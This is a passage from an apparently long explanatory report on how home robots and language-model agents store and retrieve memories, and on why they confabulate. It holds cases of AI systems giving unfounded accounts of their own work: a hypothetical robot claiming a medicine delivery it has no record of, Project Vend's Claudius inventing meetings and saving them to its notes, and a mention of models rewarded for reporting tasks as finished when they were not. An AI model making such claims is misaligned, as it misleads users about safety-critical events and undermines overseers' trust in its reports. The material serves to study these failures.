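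Lengthening the list from 50 to 200 raised the share from 0.34 to 0.75 with 10,000 vectors, but only from 0.06 to 0.21 with 100,000. The longer list also takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

A home robot may not need an approximate search. Comparing one question with 100,000 vectors of 384 numbers takes 38.4 million multiplications. A processor that does a billion a second would finish in about 0.04 seconds, too short a delay to notice in a conversation. An exact search would never skip a note, although it would still rank the white box sixth.

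### Searching by word, place and time

eMEM also looks for notes that share words with the question. When Rasheed and Kabtoul switched this off, scores fell sharply on questions about one particular record. On questions about when in a series of house tours an object first appeared, the score fell from 69 to 15 out of 100. On questions about which of the robot's vision programs had supplied a fact, it fell from 83 to 48. Many notes had nearly the same meaning, so their vectors were almost equally close to the question, and only the exact words could separate them. These two groups had just 13 and 22 questions, but the differences are large. Scores barely changed on most questions for which a rough match was enough.

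Matching words doesn't help with "medicine" and "white box", which have no words in common, but searching by place or time might. The robot could fetch everything it saw within two metres of the hall shelf, or everything it saved between eight and nine, and let the language model look through the results.

The model has to choose the right kind of search, though. eMEM did worst, scoring 64 out of 100, on questions that depend on the robot's own position, such as "Is there a chair here?" The model used a suitable search tool for only 30% of these questions. eMEM also saves each observation with the robot's position instead of the object's. A box seen from the far end of the hall may therefore be several metres from its saved position, outside the area the robot searches.

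If a search finds both an old and a new sighting, the software can prefer the new one. eMEM has an optional setting for this, which is off by default:

score = distance + α × age / half-life

The software ranks the note with the lowest score first, and distance is 1 minus the similarity. Suppose α is 0.1 and the half-life is one day, so each day of age adds 0.1 to the score. A month-old note about the pill box has a distance of 0.20 and scores 3.20. This morning's note has a distance of 0.25 and scores about 0.27, so it correctly ranks first. But a note from this morning about the laundry, with a distance of 0.9, also ranks above the month-old note. If the woman asks for the spare tablets that the robot put away last month, the software will rank that note below almost everything it has saved today. An age penalty therefore helps with questions about where something is now but hurts with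 questions about the past.

Ding and colleagues point out that without such a penalty, a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because it matches the search more closely. In the woman's case, the search would favor "Medicine is in the bathroom cabinet," which matches her question almost word for word, over "white box on hall shelf."

### Errors that start before the search

A search can't return a fact that the system failed to save, and it may return an old fact if the system failed to save the change. Most tests of memory systems score only the final answer, so they don't show which of these faults caused a wrong answer. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separately scores how well a system extracts facts from conversations, updates them and answers questions.

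They invented 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes change over 10 to 20 years, and used language models to write each user's conversations with an assistant. The conversations contain 14,948 marked facts that a memory system should save, and the test includes 3,467 questions. The researchers also had the assistant mention false facts that the user never confirms. In a longer version of the test, unrelated conversations extend each user's history from about 160,000 tokens to a million. People checked 700 of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the content correct.

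After each conversation, the researchers compared the facts the system had saved with the marked ones. For each fact that had changed, they looked for the new version among the 10 closest records. GPT-4o answered each question from the 20 closest records and also did the scoring. The table gives the results as percentages for five commercial or open-source memory systems.

| System and history | Facts saved | Accurate records | Correct updates | Correct answers | Wrong or invented answers | Missing answers |
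|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, shorter | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Mem0-Graph, shorter | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Memobase, shorter | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Supermemory, shorter | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Zep, shorter | – | – | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Mem0, longer | 3.2 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 54.6 |
| Mem0-Graph, longer | 2.2 | 41.3 | 1.5 | 32.4 | 21.8 | 45.7 |
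| Memobase, longer | 6.2 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Supermemory, longer | 53.0 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 53.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Zep, longer | – | – | 37.4 | 50.2 | 22.5 | 27.3 |

Zep has no scores for extraction because it doesn't let users list what it saved from a session.

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. The systems made a wrong update in about 1% of cases or fewer, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength, because few facts reached the updating stage. A system can't update a fact it never saved. If it has an independent 43% chance of saving each version of a fact, it will have both the old and the new version in only about 18% of cases.

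In one example, a system has recorded that a user's health improved to "good". The user then tells the assistant that it has worsened to "poor", but the system keeps the old record. A home robot could make the same error after a medication dose changes, returning last month's dose even though its search worked perfectly.

Comparing the two histories suggests that early errors carry forward. In the longer history, Mem0 saved 3% of the facts, compared with 43% in the shorter one, and its correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. It could still answer some questions, probably because some of them ask about things the user never mentioned, and a system with an empty store gets those right.

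Saving more doesn't guarantee better answers. Supermemory saved a larger share of the facts in the longer history, but it still answered 54% of questions correctly. It also saved 77,134 records, up from 22,551, and only 30% of them were accurate. It resisted 37% of the planted false facts, down from 52%.

HaluMem doesn't score the search itself, so some of its wrong answers may come from records that were in the store but not among the 20 closest.

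### The right day and the wrong event

In *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how well memory systems find stored records. They simulated several days in a household, with conversations, moved objects and changed device settings, and wrote 310 questions about what had happened. Each memory system could pass five records to the model that answered the questions.

Mem0 retrieved at least one record from a relevant session for 82% of the questions, but the five records it retrieved covered on average only 38% of the events needed for the answer. For another system, A-mem, the figures were 84% and 36%. The second measure is stricter because it counts every needed event, but the gap also reflects a real difficulty, since a single session may include dozens of moved objects and changed settings.

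In one case, Bob's weekend coffee routine starts at 8:30. One tired evening, he sets the coffee timer to 4:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 7:00 in the morning. The model was asked what time Bob set by mistake and what time the robot changed it to. Mem0 retrieved the correction and the more prominent record of the weekend routine but missed the one-off mistake, so the model answered 8:30 and 7:00. A robot asked about this morning's tablets could make the same kind of error if it has stored a month of similar deliveries.

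Zhang and colleagues built ObsMem to deal with such changes. For each object or device, it keeps the current value and a dated list of all earlier ones. When the robot sees the pill box on the kitchen table, "kitchen table" becomes the current location and "hall shelf" stays in the history, so the robot can say where the box is and where it used to be. If Bob tells the robot that he has moved the box, ObsMem saves his remark as a report, which counts for less than a sighting.

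ObsMem also marks how far the robot can rely on each value. A value is fresh if the robot saw it directly and nothing has happened since that might have changed it. It is stale if one such event has happened or if it rests only on a report, and uncertain if several such events have happened. If the robot finds evidence against the value, ObsMem marks it as contradicted.

ObsMem's five records covered 54% of the necessary events, and its answers scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for A-mem, the best of the other systems. ObsMem did poorly on questions about unseen changes, scoring 0.28, and removing the reliability marks lowered that to zero, though there were only six such questions.

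The marks can also be wrong when the robot misses an event, because ObsMem calculates them from events that might have changed the value. If somebody moves the pill box while the robot is charging in another room, the robot may not detect the move and may keep the old location marked as fresh. The simulation also supplied a name for every object and a list of who could see each event, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

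### Acting on an old location

In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can act on what they remember. They began by inspecting 100 failures on an older benchmark for simulated robots, 91 of which fell into four groups. In 35, the model had forgotten a visual detail. In 31, it had failed to record something an action revealed, such as a locked cabinet. In 18, it had overlooked a change in the room, and in 7, it had failed to apply an earlier lesson.

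They then built 2,554 tasks in simulated homes, divided into four groups that match these errors. In each one, the model receives a history of earlier activity, most of it irrelevant, and has to use it to complete a new task.

- *Passive Observation*: a laptop is visible on a cluttered coffee table during other work, and the model later has to find it.
- *Dynamic Tracking*: a book moves from the bed to a box and then to the desk, and the model has to fetch it from the desk.
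- *Interaction Failure*: the top drawer turns out to be locked, and the model later has to choose another.
- *Experience Generalization*: a person corrects the robot until the knife and the spoon are in the drawer, and the model then has to decide where the fork belongs.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed. The average gives the four groups equal weight.

| Model | Average | Passive Observation | Dynamic Tracking | Interaction Failure | Experience Generalization |
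|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64.2 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.8 | 63.5 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.3 | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with EMem | 58.9 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 62.1 |

The four strongest models all did worst on Dynamic Tracking, which covers cases like the moved pill box. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra, the model that controls HomeBody, so the scores may understate what the newest models can do.

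The models had the whole history as text in their context windows, so these failures weren't caused by failed retrieval. The model went to the bed even though its history recorded that the book was on the desk. Liang and colleagues examined 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini and found that 61.3% began when the model acted on something its own history contradicted. They concluded that the difficulty in Dynamic Tracking was replacing old information with new, and that keeping more history would not have solved it.

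When GPT-5.4-mini also received as many past images as would fit, its average on 800 tasks fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and each step took 39 seconds instead of 4. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that saved images worked better than written descriptions, but their model could ask for particular images, whereas GPT-5.4-mini received a long series at once and had to pick out the relevant ones.

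EMem, in the last row, is Liang and colleagues' own memory system and is unrelated to eMEM. It keeps one current location for each object and replaces it after every change. A separate list records past events, and a third store links objects to rooms so that the kitchen mug doesn't get mixed up with the bedroom mug. With EMem, GPT-5.4-mini completed more than twice as many Dynamic Tracking tasks.

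A memory system can become too specialised in tracking moved objects. TeleMem, using the same model, had the best result on Dynamic Tracking, at 72%, but scored only 4.2% on Interaction Failure. A robot using it would find the pill box after it was moved, but would keep trying to open a locked drawer.

### Unrelated work between seeing and doing

A robot normally does many other things between seeing the pill box and fetching it. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) first tested memory without such interruptions. In each of their 16 simulated tasks, a robot arm must remember something it can no longer see. In one, containers cover several coloured cubes and then swap places, and the robot has to uncover the cube of a given colour.

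The same robot model completed 17.9% of tasks without memory and 44.5% with the best form of memory, which fed selected past camera frames into the part that controls the arm. People scored 90.5%, but they only had to choose the next step from a list while a planner carried out the movements flawlessly. On a real arm, memory raised successes from 4 to 25 out of 40 attempts.

*RoboMME-Interference* (2026) makes the tasks harder by placing unrelated sessions between the relevant demonstration and the task. With enough unrelated sessions, models that stored past frames or compressed them into a fixed-size memory did about as badly as they had with no history. Models that kept short written goals retained a small advantage, but their best scores had been lower to begin with.

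The lost ability fully returned when the software first searched for the relevant session and gave the model only that one, however many unrelated sessions there were. But the search compared the current view with past ones, and in this test the two looked alike. In a home, the robot may see the pill box on a bright morning and have to fetch it in the evening with the lamp on. *RoboMME-Interference* also divides the history into sessions, but a robot that runs all day records one continuous stream.

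### Dates, expiry and a second look

A timestamp shows how old a record is, but not whether a record from ten past eight is still good at noon. That depends on how often people move the object. If moves happen at random, with an average of T hours between them, the chance that somebody has moved the object after t hours is:

chance = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If people move a pill box every eight hours on average, the chance that they have moved it by noon is about 38%. A designer who accepts a 10% risk would let the record expire after about 50 minutes. For a wardrobe that people move once in five years, the record would expire after about six months at the same risk. The validity period should therefore depend on the kind of object, and the robot has to learn T, the average time between moves, from experience. The formula is only a rough guide, because people tend to move a pill box at mealtimes and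 leave it alone for hours in between.

An expired record is still useful. The hall shelf remains the best place to start looking, so the robot should keep the record but lower its confidence in it.

Delivery records need no validity period, because a record that the robot handed over the tablets at 8:10 will still be true next year.

Keeping old values alongside new ones lets the robot answer questions about the past, but it also gives the model more chances to pick the wrong value, as in the Dynamic Tracking tasks. The software should store the current value separately and send the history to the model only when the question is about the past.

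The robot can't detect a move it didn't see by any of these means. It has to look again, ideally before it acts on the record. Looking takes time, and a glance at the hall won't reveal a box in a closed drawer. The robot should also record failed searches, for example "no white box on hall shelf, 12.05". Otherwise the morning's note will still be its latest record of the box, and it will go back to the same shelf at the next request.

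## Confabulation: why a system with a gap gives a confident answer

At noon a woman asks her robot, "Did you bring me my medicine this morning?" The robot searches its log and notes and finds nothing about a delivery today. It answers, "Yes, I brought it to you at eight."

Confabulation is an answer about the past, given as if remembered, that none of the machine's records support. This definition doesn't require the answer to be false or the machine to believe it. Doctors, who used the word first, usually require both.

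### Confabulation in patients

StatPearls, a medical reference work, defines confabulation as a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory without intending to deceive. The patient believes the account, so doctors also call confabulation "honest lying". It is most often reported in Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like inventions from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a gap in memory. The robot's answer resembles what doctors now usually call provoked confabulation, which comes in reply to a question, rather than spontaneous confabulation.

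*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old patient, C, who said he had been in hospital for two days when he had been there for about ten weeks. He also said that his brother had moved abroad and they no longer met, although his brother visited him every week. C said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before; he had held that job, but 30 years earlier.

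Many confabulations contain real pieces of a patient's life. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that by far the most frequent type is "habits confabulation", in which a patient describes a routine as if it were a single event. Bizarre or fantastic stories accounted for less than 5% of the total in the studies they review.

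Plausible confabulations are hard to detect. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that a neurologist had noticed he had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A robot that fills a gap in its memory with its usual delivery time is hard to catch for the same reason.

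Further questions may not expose the invention. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with brain damage who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. Similarly, if the woman asks her robot "Are you sure?", it may add a detail that fits its first answer, but that consistency wouldn't be evidence that the events happened.

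Memory loss alone doesn't make people confabulate. The hippocampus is essential for remembering events, but Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that patients who have completely lost it on both sides of the brain have amnesia and don't confabulate. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism of confabulation, and robots have nothing like a hippocampus, but losing a memory and inventing one are separate faults in machines too.

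### Lies, old records and hallucinations

To recognise confabulation, an engineer has to compare the answer with what was in the model's context window at the time. A confabulated answer fills a gap in that record. If the window contained the log entry "8.05, delivery failed, drawer jammed" and the robot still said it had brought the medicine, its answer would contradict the record instead. The robot might have misread the log, or it might be lying, for example because training had rewarded the model for reporting tasks as finished whether or not it had finished them.

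A stale record is a different problem. If the robot says, "At ten past eight the pill box was on the hall shelf," its record supports that statement, even if somebody moved the box at nine.

Hallucination is a much wider term than confabulation. It covers fluent output that is false or has no basis, including output that isn't about something the machine saw or did, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word or the title of an article that doesn't exist.

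*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulation more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate the text. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

This definition fits questions that the model answers inconsistently, but it could miss confabulation by the woman's robot. If the robot has delivered her medicine at eight for months, it may say "eight" every time she asks. The routine makes its answer consistent, even though it has no record of this morning.

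### Does the word make machines seem human?

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* objects to describing AI in human terms. It argues that models that write in the first person can persuade people that they have a real intellect and personality, and that companies design them to encourage this impression. The psychiatric term "confabulation" could strengthen it, since a patient who confabulates is a conscious person who believes the story. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* compares language models to people more cautiously, calling their errors "functionally analogous" to human ones.

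"Hallucination" has the same drawback. Some commenters told NIST, the American standards institute, that "hallucination" and "fabrication" make generative AI seem human, and that this is itself a risk. HITRUST, which sets security standards, quotes the passage from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that reports these comments.

The definition of confabulation used here does not assume that a machine has a humanlike mind, so an engineer can apply it by checking whether a record supports an answer. The term is also more useful than "hallucination", which suggests a false perception and might lead an engineer to inspect the camera when the fault is a missing log entry. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, likewise argue that a more precise metaphor can improve people's understanding of these systems.

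The objection is stronger when applied to what the robot tells its owner. A robot that says "I remember bringing it to you" invites her to trust it as she would trust a person's memory. She can tell what the claim is based on if the robot instead says "My log shows a delivery at eight", provided the log does show one.

### A guess that happens to be right

Suppose the robot did bring the medicine at eight, but a power cut erased the log entry before it reached flash memory. The robot still has entries from earlier days, nearly all showing a delivery at eight. It correctly says, "I brought it at eight."

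Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulation can be true. Many clinical definitions rule this out, and the five he quotes all describe the account or belief as false or inaccurate. A patient who has lost access to the facts of his life might happen to give the right number when asked his age. He would have produced a wrong number in the same way, so it makes little sense to call only the wrong one a confabulation.

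By Bernecker's own definition, a person confabulates when what they seem to remember does not depend on an earlier representation of the event. Genuine remembering requires that dependence.

The robot's answer fails this test. If the robot had not brought the medicine this morning, today's log would be just as empty and the earlier entries would be the same, so it would still say "I brought it at eight." The woman therefore learns nothing from the answer about this morning that she couldn't have worked out from the routine.

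If the robot delivers the medicine on 95 mornings out of 100 and always says that it did, 95% of its answers will be right when she asks every day. But she is more likely to ask when something seems wrong. If she asks on all five missed mornings and on 15 of the others, five of the robot's 20 answers, or 25%, will be wrong. Each wrong answer could make her miss a dose.

The routine is still evidence, and Bernecker argues that some confabulations have good grounds. The robot's mistake is to present a reasonable estimate as a memory of a particular event. It could use the routine honestly by saying, "I usually bring it at eight, but I have no record of this morning."

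Bernecker's test also helps with a case that the simple definition leaves unclear. Suppose the delivery record is intact, but the search misses it and the robot guesses "eight" from habit. The guess matches the record, but it isn't a memory, because the robot would have given the same answer without the record. The engineer should therefore check which record the model used, since finding a matching one later isn't enough.

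### How an empty search leads to a fluent answer

A confident made-up answer often starts with a question that takes an event for granted. "What time did you bring my medicine?" assumes the medicine was delivered. The model can give a time or reject the assumption, and giving a time is the more natural reply. "Did you bring my medicine?" assumes less, but "yes" is still an easy answer.

The context window may contain no record of an event because a chip wore out, a summary left out the detail or a search used the wrong word. The model receives the same empty result in each case, and unless the software adds an explanation, the model can't distinguish a missing record from an event that never happened.

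But the model has learned from a vast amount of text what answers to such questions look like. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be turned into such a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The judge accepts a statement if its probability is above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing it on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and they prove that:

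rate of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging − (number of true statements / number of possible errors) − δ

δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and it is normally small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, the ratio in brackets is below 1%, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the judge is wrong about 30% of the statements, the model's error rate will be at least 59% minus δ.

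A model can judge spelling with few errors because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but it has to learn each birthday separately. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

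The model can learn from its training text how a helpful assistant usually replies, but that text contains nothing about this morning's delivery. Under the theory, a model can still avoid inventing a reply, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance when it has no record, so they also had to explain why models often don't.

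### When a guess pays

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the way developers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with p = 1/365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

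If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score becomes:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. At 60% confidence the model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while at 80% it would gain 0.2.

To set the confidence threshold for answering at t, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t) points. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that the model can guess only when a guess is worthwhile.

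The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 6 right. With no penalty, the first scores 70 and the second 76. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first still scores 70, but the second loses 72 points for its 24 errors and scores 4.

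But a penalty of 3 would not stop the robot with the regular routine from guessing. Its guess has a 95% chance of being right, so answering has an expected score of 0.8. The penalty would have to exceed 19 before not answering scored better. A wrong answer about medicine may well be that much worse than no answer, but a designer would need a different penalty for every kind of question. Even then, a score based only on correctness can't distinguish a remembered delivery from a lucky guess. The test would also have to check whether a record supported the answer.

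### How strong is the explanation?

A penalty works only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate it. Under a penalty of 3, a model that estimates its chance at 80% when the true figure is 60% will answer and, on average, lose points.

Benchmark scores also don't fully explain how companies train their models. A developer can reward "I don't know" in training even if public benchmarks don't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several training methods have reduced hallucinations. They argue only that the benchmarks work against such efforts, because a more cautious model ranks lower on leaderboards. This is plausible, but they support it with mathematics and a survey of scoring rules. An experiment could test it by training the same model with scoring that rewards "I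 don't know" and with scoring that doesn't, then comparing how often it invents answers.

Searching the robot's records doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search fails and not answering is still scored as an error, the model will score higher on average by guessing.

There is also evidence that models with a gap often abstain instead of inventing an answer. In HaluMem, the test of memory systems by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o answered questions from Mem0's records. Mem0 saved far fewer facts from the longer history than from the shorter one, but GPT-4o's rate of wrong or invented answers fell slightly, while missing answers roughly doubled. About one answer in six was still wrong or invented, but abstention was already common in this older model, at least in that set-up.

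DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays and GPT-4o's missing answers show how much behaviour varies with the model and the task. Both models are well behind those in use in late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, the model in the HomeBody robot, so their results can't be used to estimate how often newer models confabulate. Newer models may abstain more often.

### Robot planners and objects that don't exist

A robot can also accept a false assumption when it plans an action. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave language models household tasks that didn't match the room. Each model received an instruction and a list of the objects present, and had to write formal goals for the robot, such as "book on shelf". The test used 2,574 prompts across two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

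The researchers altered ordinary prompts in four ways:

- *Extra object*: the instruction mentions something that isn't in the room, such as a printer that the robot should avoid while moving books.
- *Missing object*: the list leaves out something the task needs.
- *New name*: the list uses a synonym, such as "washer" for "washing machine", and the model has to use it too.
- *Wrong room*: the list contains none of the objects that the task needs.

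When an object was missing or the room was wrong, the correct response was to produce no plan. The table shows the percentage of objects in each model's output that were not on the list, for some of the 12 models in VirtualHome.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Extra object | Missing object | New name | Wrong room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
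| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

Nearly every model had the most trouble with the wrong room. The figures for new names are less worrying, because a model that writes "washing machine" instead of "washer" is mislabeling a real object. Such mislabeling accounts for Claude's highest score.

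Larger models generally made fewer of these errors, but newer ones weren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash in the wrong room. Its error rate was 36.0% when it reasoned at length before answering and 18.4% when it didn't. In BEHAVIOR, where the instructions were simpler, the rates were 12.6% and zero. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that models try to complete the task by filling in what is missing, and longer reasoning may give them more opportunity to do so.

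Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model to refuse a task in words. When asked to turn on a light in a room with no light on its list, it replied that it could not fulfil the request, but it didn't refuse consistently. The other models could at best leave the plan empty.

A model can also fail without inventing an object. When an instruction called for a washing machine and the list contained only a bathroom and a shower, one model planned to turn on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up, then had the robot pick up a pair of trousers. Neither plan contains a hallucination by the measure in the table, so a low score doesn't guarantee a safe plan. A home robot that can't find the woman's tablets might bring her somebody else's.

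The researchers then gave three of the smaller models feedback and asked them to revise their plans. General advice helped only a little in the wrong room. Naming the invented objects helped more, but the revised plans still mentioned 25% to 42% of the missing objects the researchers checked for. The models had a correct list and an explicit correction, so more information alone wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

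HEAL is strong evidence that models may accept an instruction's assumptions. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the model had a complete list of the room's contents and could have checked each object against it. The robot with an empty log has no such list of this morning's events. The test also covered only written plans and didn't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra. Repeating it with past events, for example by asking when a robot delivered something it never delivered, would come closer to the woman's question.

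### The meeting that never took place

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a first-hand account of an agent that invented past events during real work. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and answered customers. Its full history would not fit in its context window, so it had tools for keeping notes.

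On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius wrote that it might look for "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with the team that never took place, in which it was told that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop, with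 the invented meeting still in its notes.

The conversation with Sarah, the contract signing and the security meeting all fit the definition of confabulation. Claudius described them as past events, but they never happened and so left no genuine record. The later claims also resemble Henry's story about his adopted children, because each followed a challenge and the last one explained away the earlier behaviour.

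But the case fits the guessing argument only loosely. Nobody was scoring Claudius's answers, although earlier training could have made it more likely to guess. Anthropic doesn't report anyone asking Claudius a question that implied a meeting with the security team had happened. Claudius's claim about the meeting looks more like an attempt to make sense of a confusing situation than a guess at a missing fact.

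Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages actually went through Slack, a workplace chat service. This may have contributed, but so may the long history, the notes or the model itself. To separate these causes, the company would have to run the shop many times, changing one at a time. One episode can't show how often such inventions occur, but it shows that an agent can produce them during ordinary work, without a researcher trying to provoke them.

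## False records: inventions and errors that are saved and read back

Suppose the robot has no record of this morning's medicine, tells the woman it brought the medicine at eight, and then writes "medicine brought at 8:00" in its log. When she asks again in the evening, the robot finds that entry and repeats its answer. The second answer is based on a record, so it is not a confabulation by the definition used here, although it is as unfounded as the first. An engineer who traces an answer to a record therefore also needs to find out where the record came from.

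Claudius, the shop agent in Anthropic's Project Vend, left a record of this kind when its notes described a meeting that never took place.

### From one invention to a daily habit

At the end of the week, a language model summarises the robot's log. Seven entries record that medicine was "brought" at eight o'clock, one of them invented, and the model writes "takes medicine at eight every day". The summary turns a week of entries into a general rule and replaces "brought" with "takes", although the robot never saw the woman swallow anything. A month later, after the clean-up program has deleted the daily entries, a nurse asks whether the woman takes her tablets regularly, and the robot cites the summary as evidence.

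The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns about the second change, in which a robot saves an inferred outcome as if it had observed it.

Summaries can also remove signs of doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with an agent that decides which files an employee may use. A conversation included a false passing remark that the employee had been promoted to administrator. Two commercial memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, rewrote the remark as a plain fact in all ten trials, while a simpler store that kept the original wording never did.

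What the agent did then depended on the wording. When told flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models granted every request that an administrator could make. When told "Alice is probably an admin", two granted none of the improper requests and the other three granted some. Naming the source made much less difference, and on most models "reportedly" worked no better than a flat statement.

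This can happen even when no one lies. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a conversation that the memory product never received. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. These are small, hand-built scenarios about file access, but a home robot's memory could similarly save "I think I brought it at about eight" without the "I think".

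A summary can also drop the circumstances that made a fact true. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which one resident was ill for ten days and objects moved to the sickroom. A language model revised the robot's notes every night. A week after the resident recovered, 426 notes still placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. Most of these notes included a time of day or the word "always", and none mentioned the illness. Nobody had told the model about the illness, so it could only have guessed the cause. In a further test, the researchers supplied the cause, but a later update dropped it in seven of eight runs.

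Robots that could read their original sightings chose the right room first about 85% of the time, compared with about 77% for those with only written notes. The originals can also be used to check a summary. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a conclusion saved without its source could be worse than an empty memory. Four of the eight models tested gave a confident wrong answer based on such a conclusion instead of abstaining.

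### Detector mistakes and merged pill boxes

A false record can also start when software misreads a camera image. The object detector, the program that names things in images, might mistake a packet of dishwasher tablets for medicine. Or the software might treat the woman's pill box and her husband's similar one as the same object. The table traces all three errors.

| Stage | Invented delivery | Detector's mistake | Merged boxes |
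|---|---|---|---|
| First record | "Medicine brought at 8:00" | "Medicine under kitchen sink" | One pill box, with sightings in the hall and the bedroom |
| Weekly summary | "Takes medicine at eight every day" | "Keeps her medicine under the sink" | "Her pill box moves between hall and bedroom" |
| Next month | The robot tells a nurse that she never misses a dose | The robot brings her dishwasher tablets | The robot brings her husband's tablets |

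If the detector wrongly reports medicine each of the 20 times the robot passes the sink, the store may count 20 sightings. Together they provide little more evidence than one sighting, because they repeat the same error. Similarly, 30 pictures from one spot help a lost robot work out where it is little more than a single picture does.

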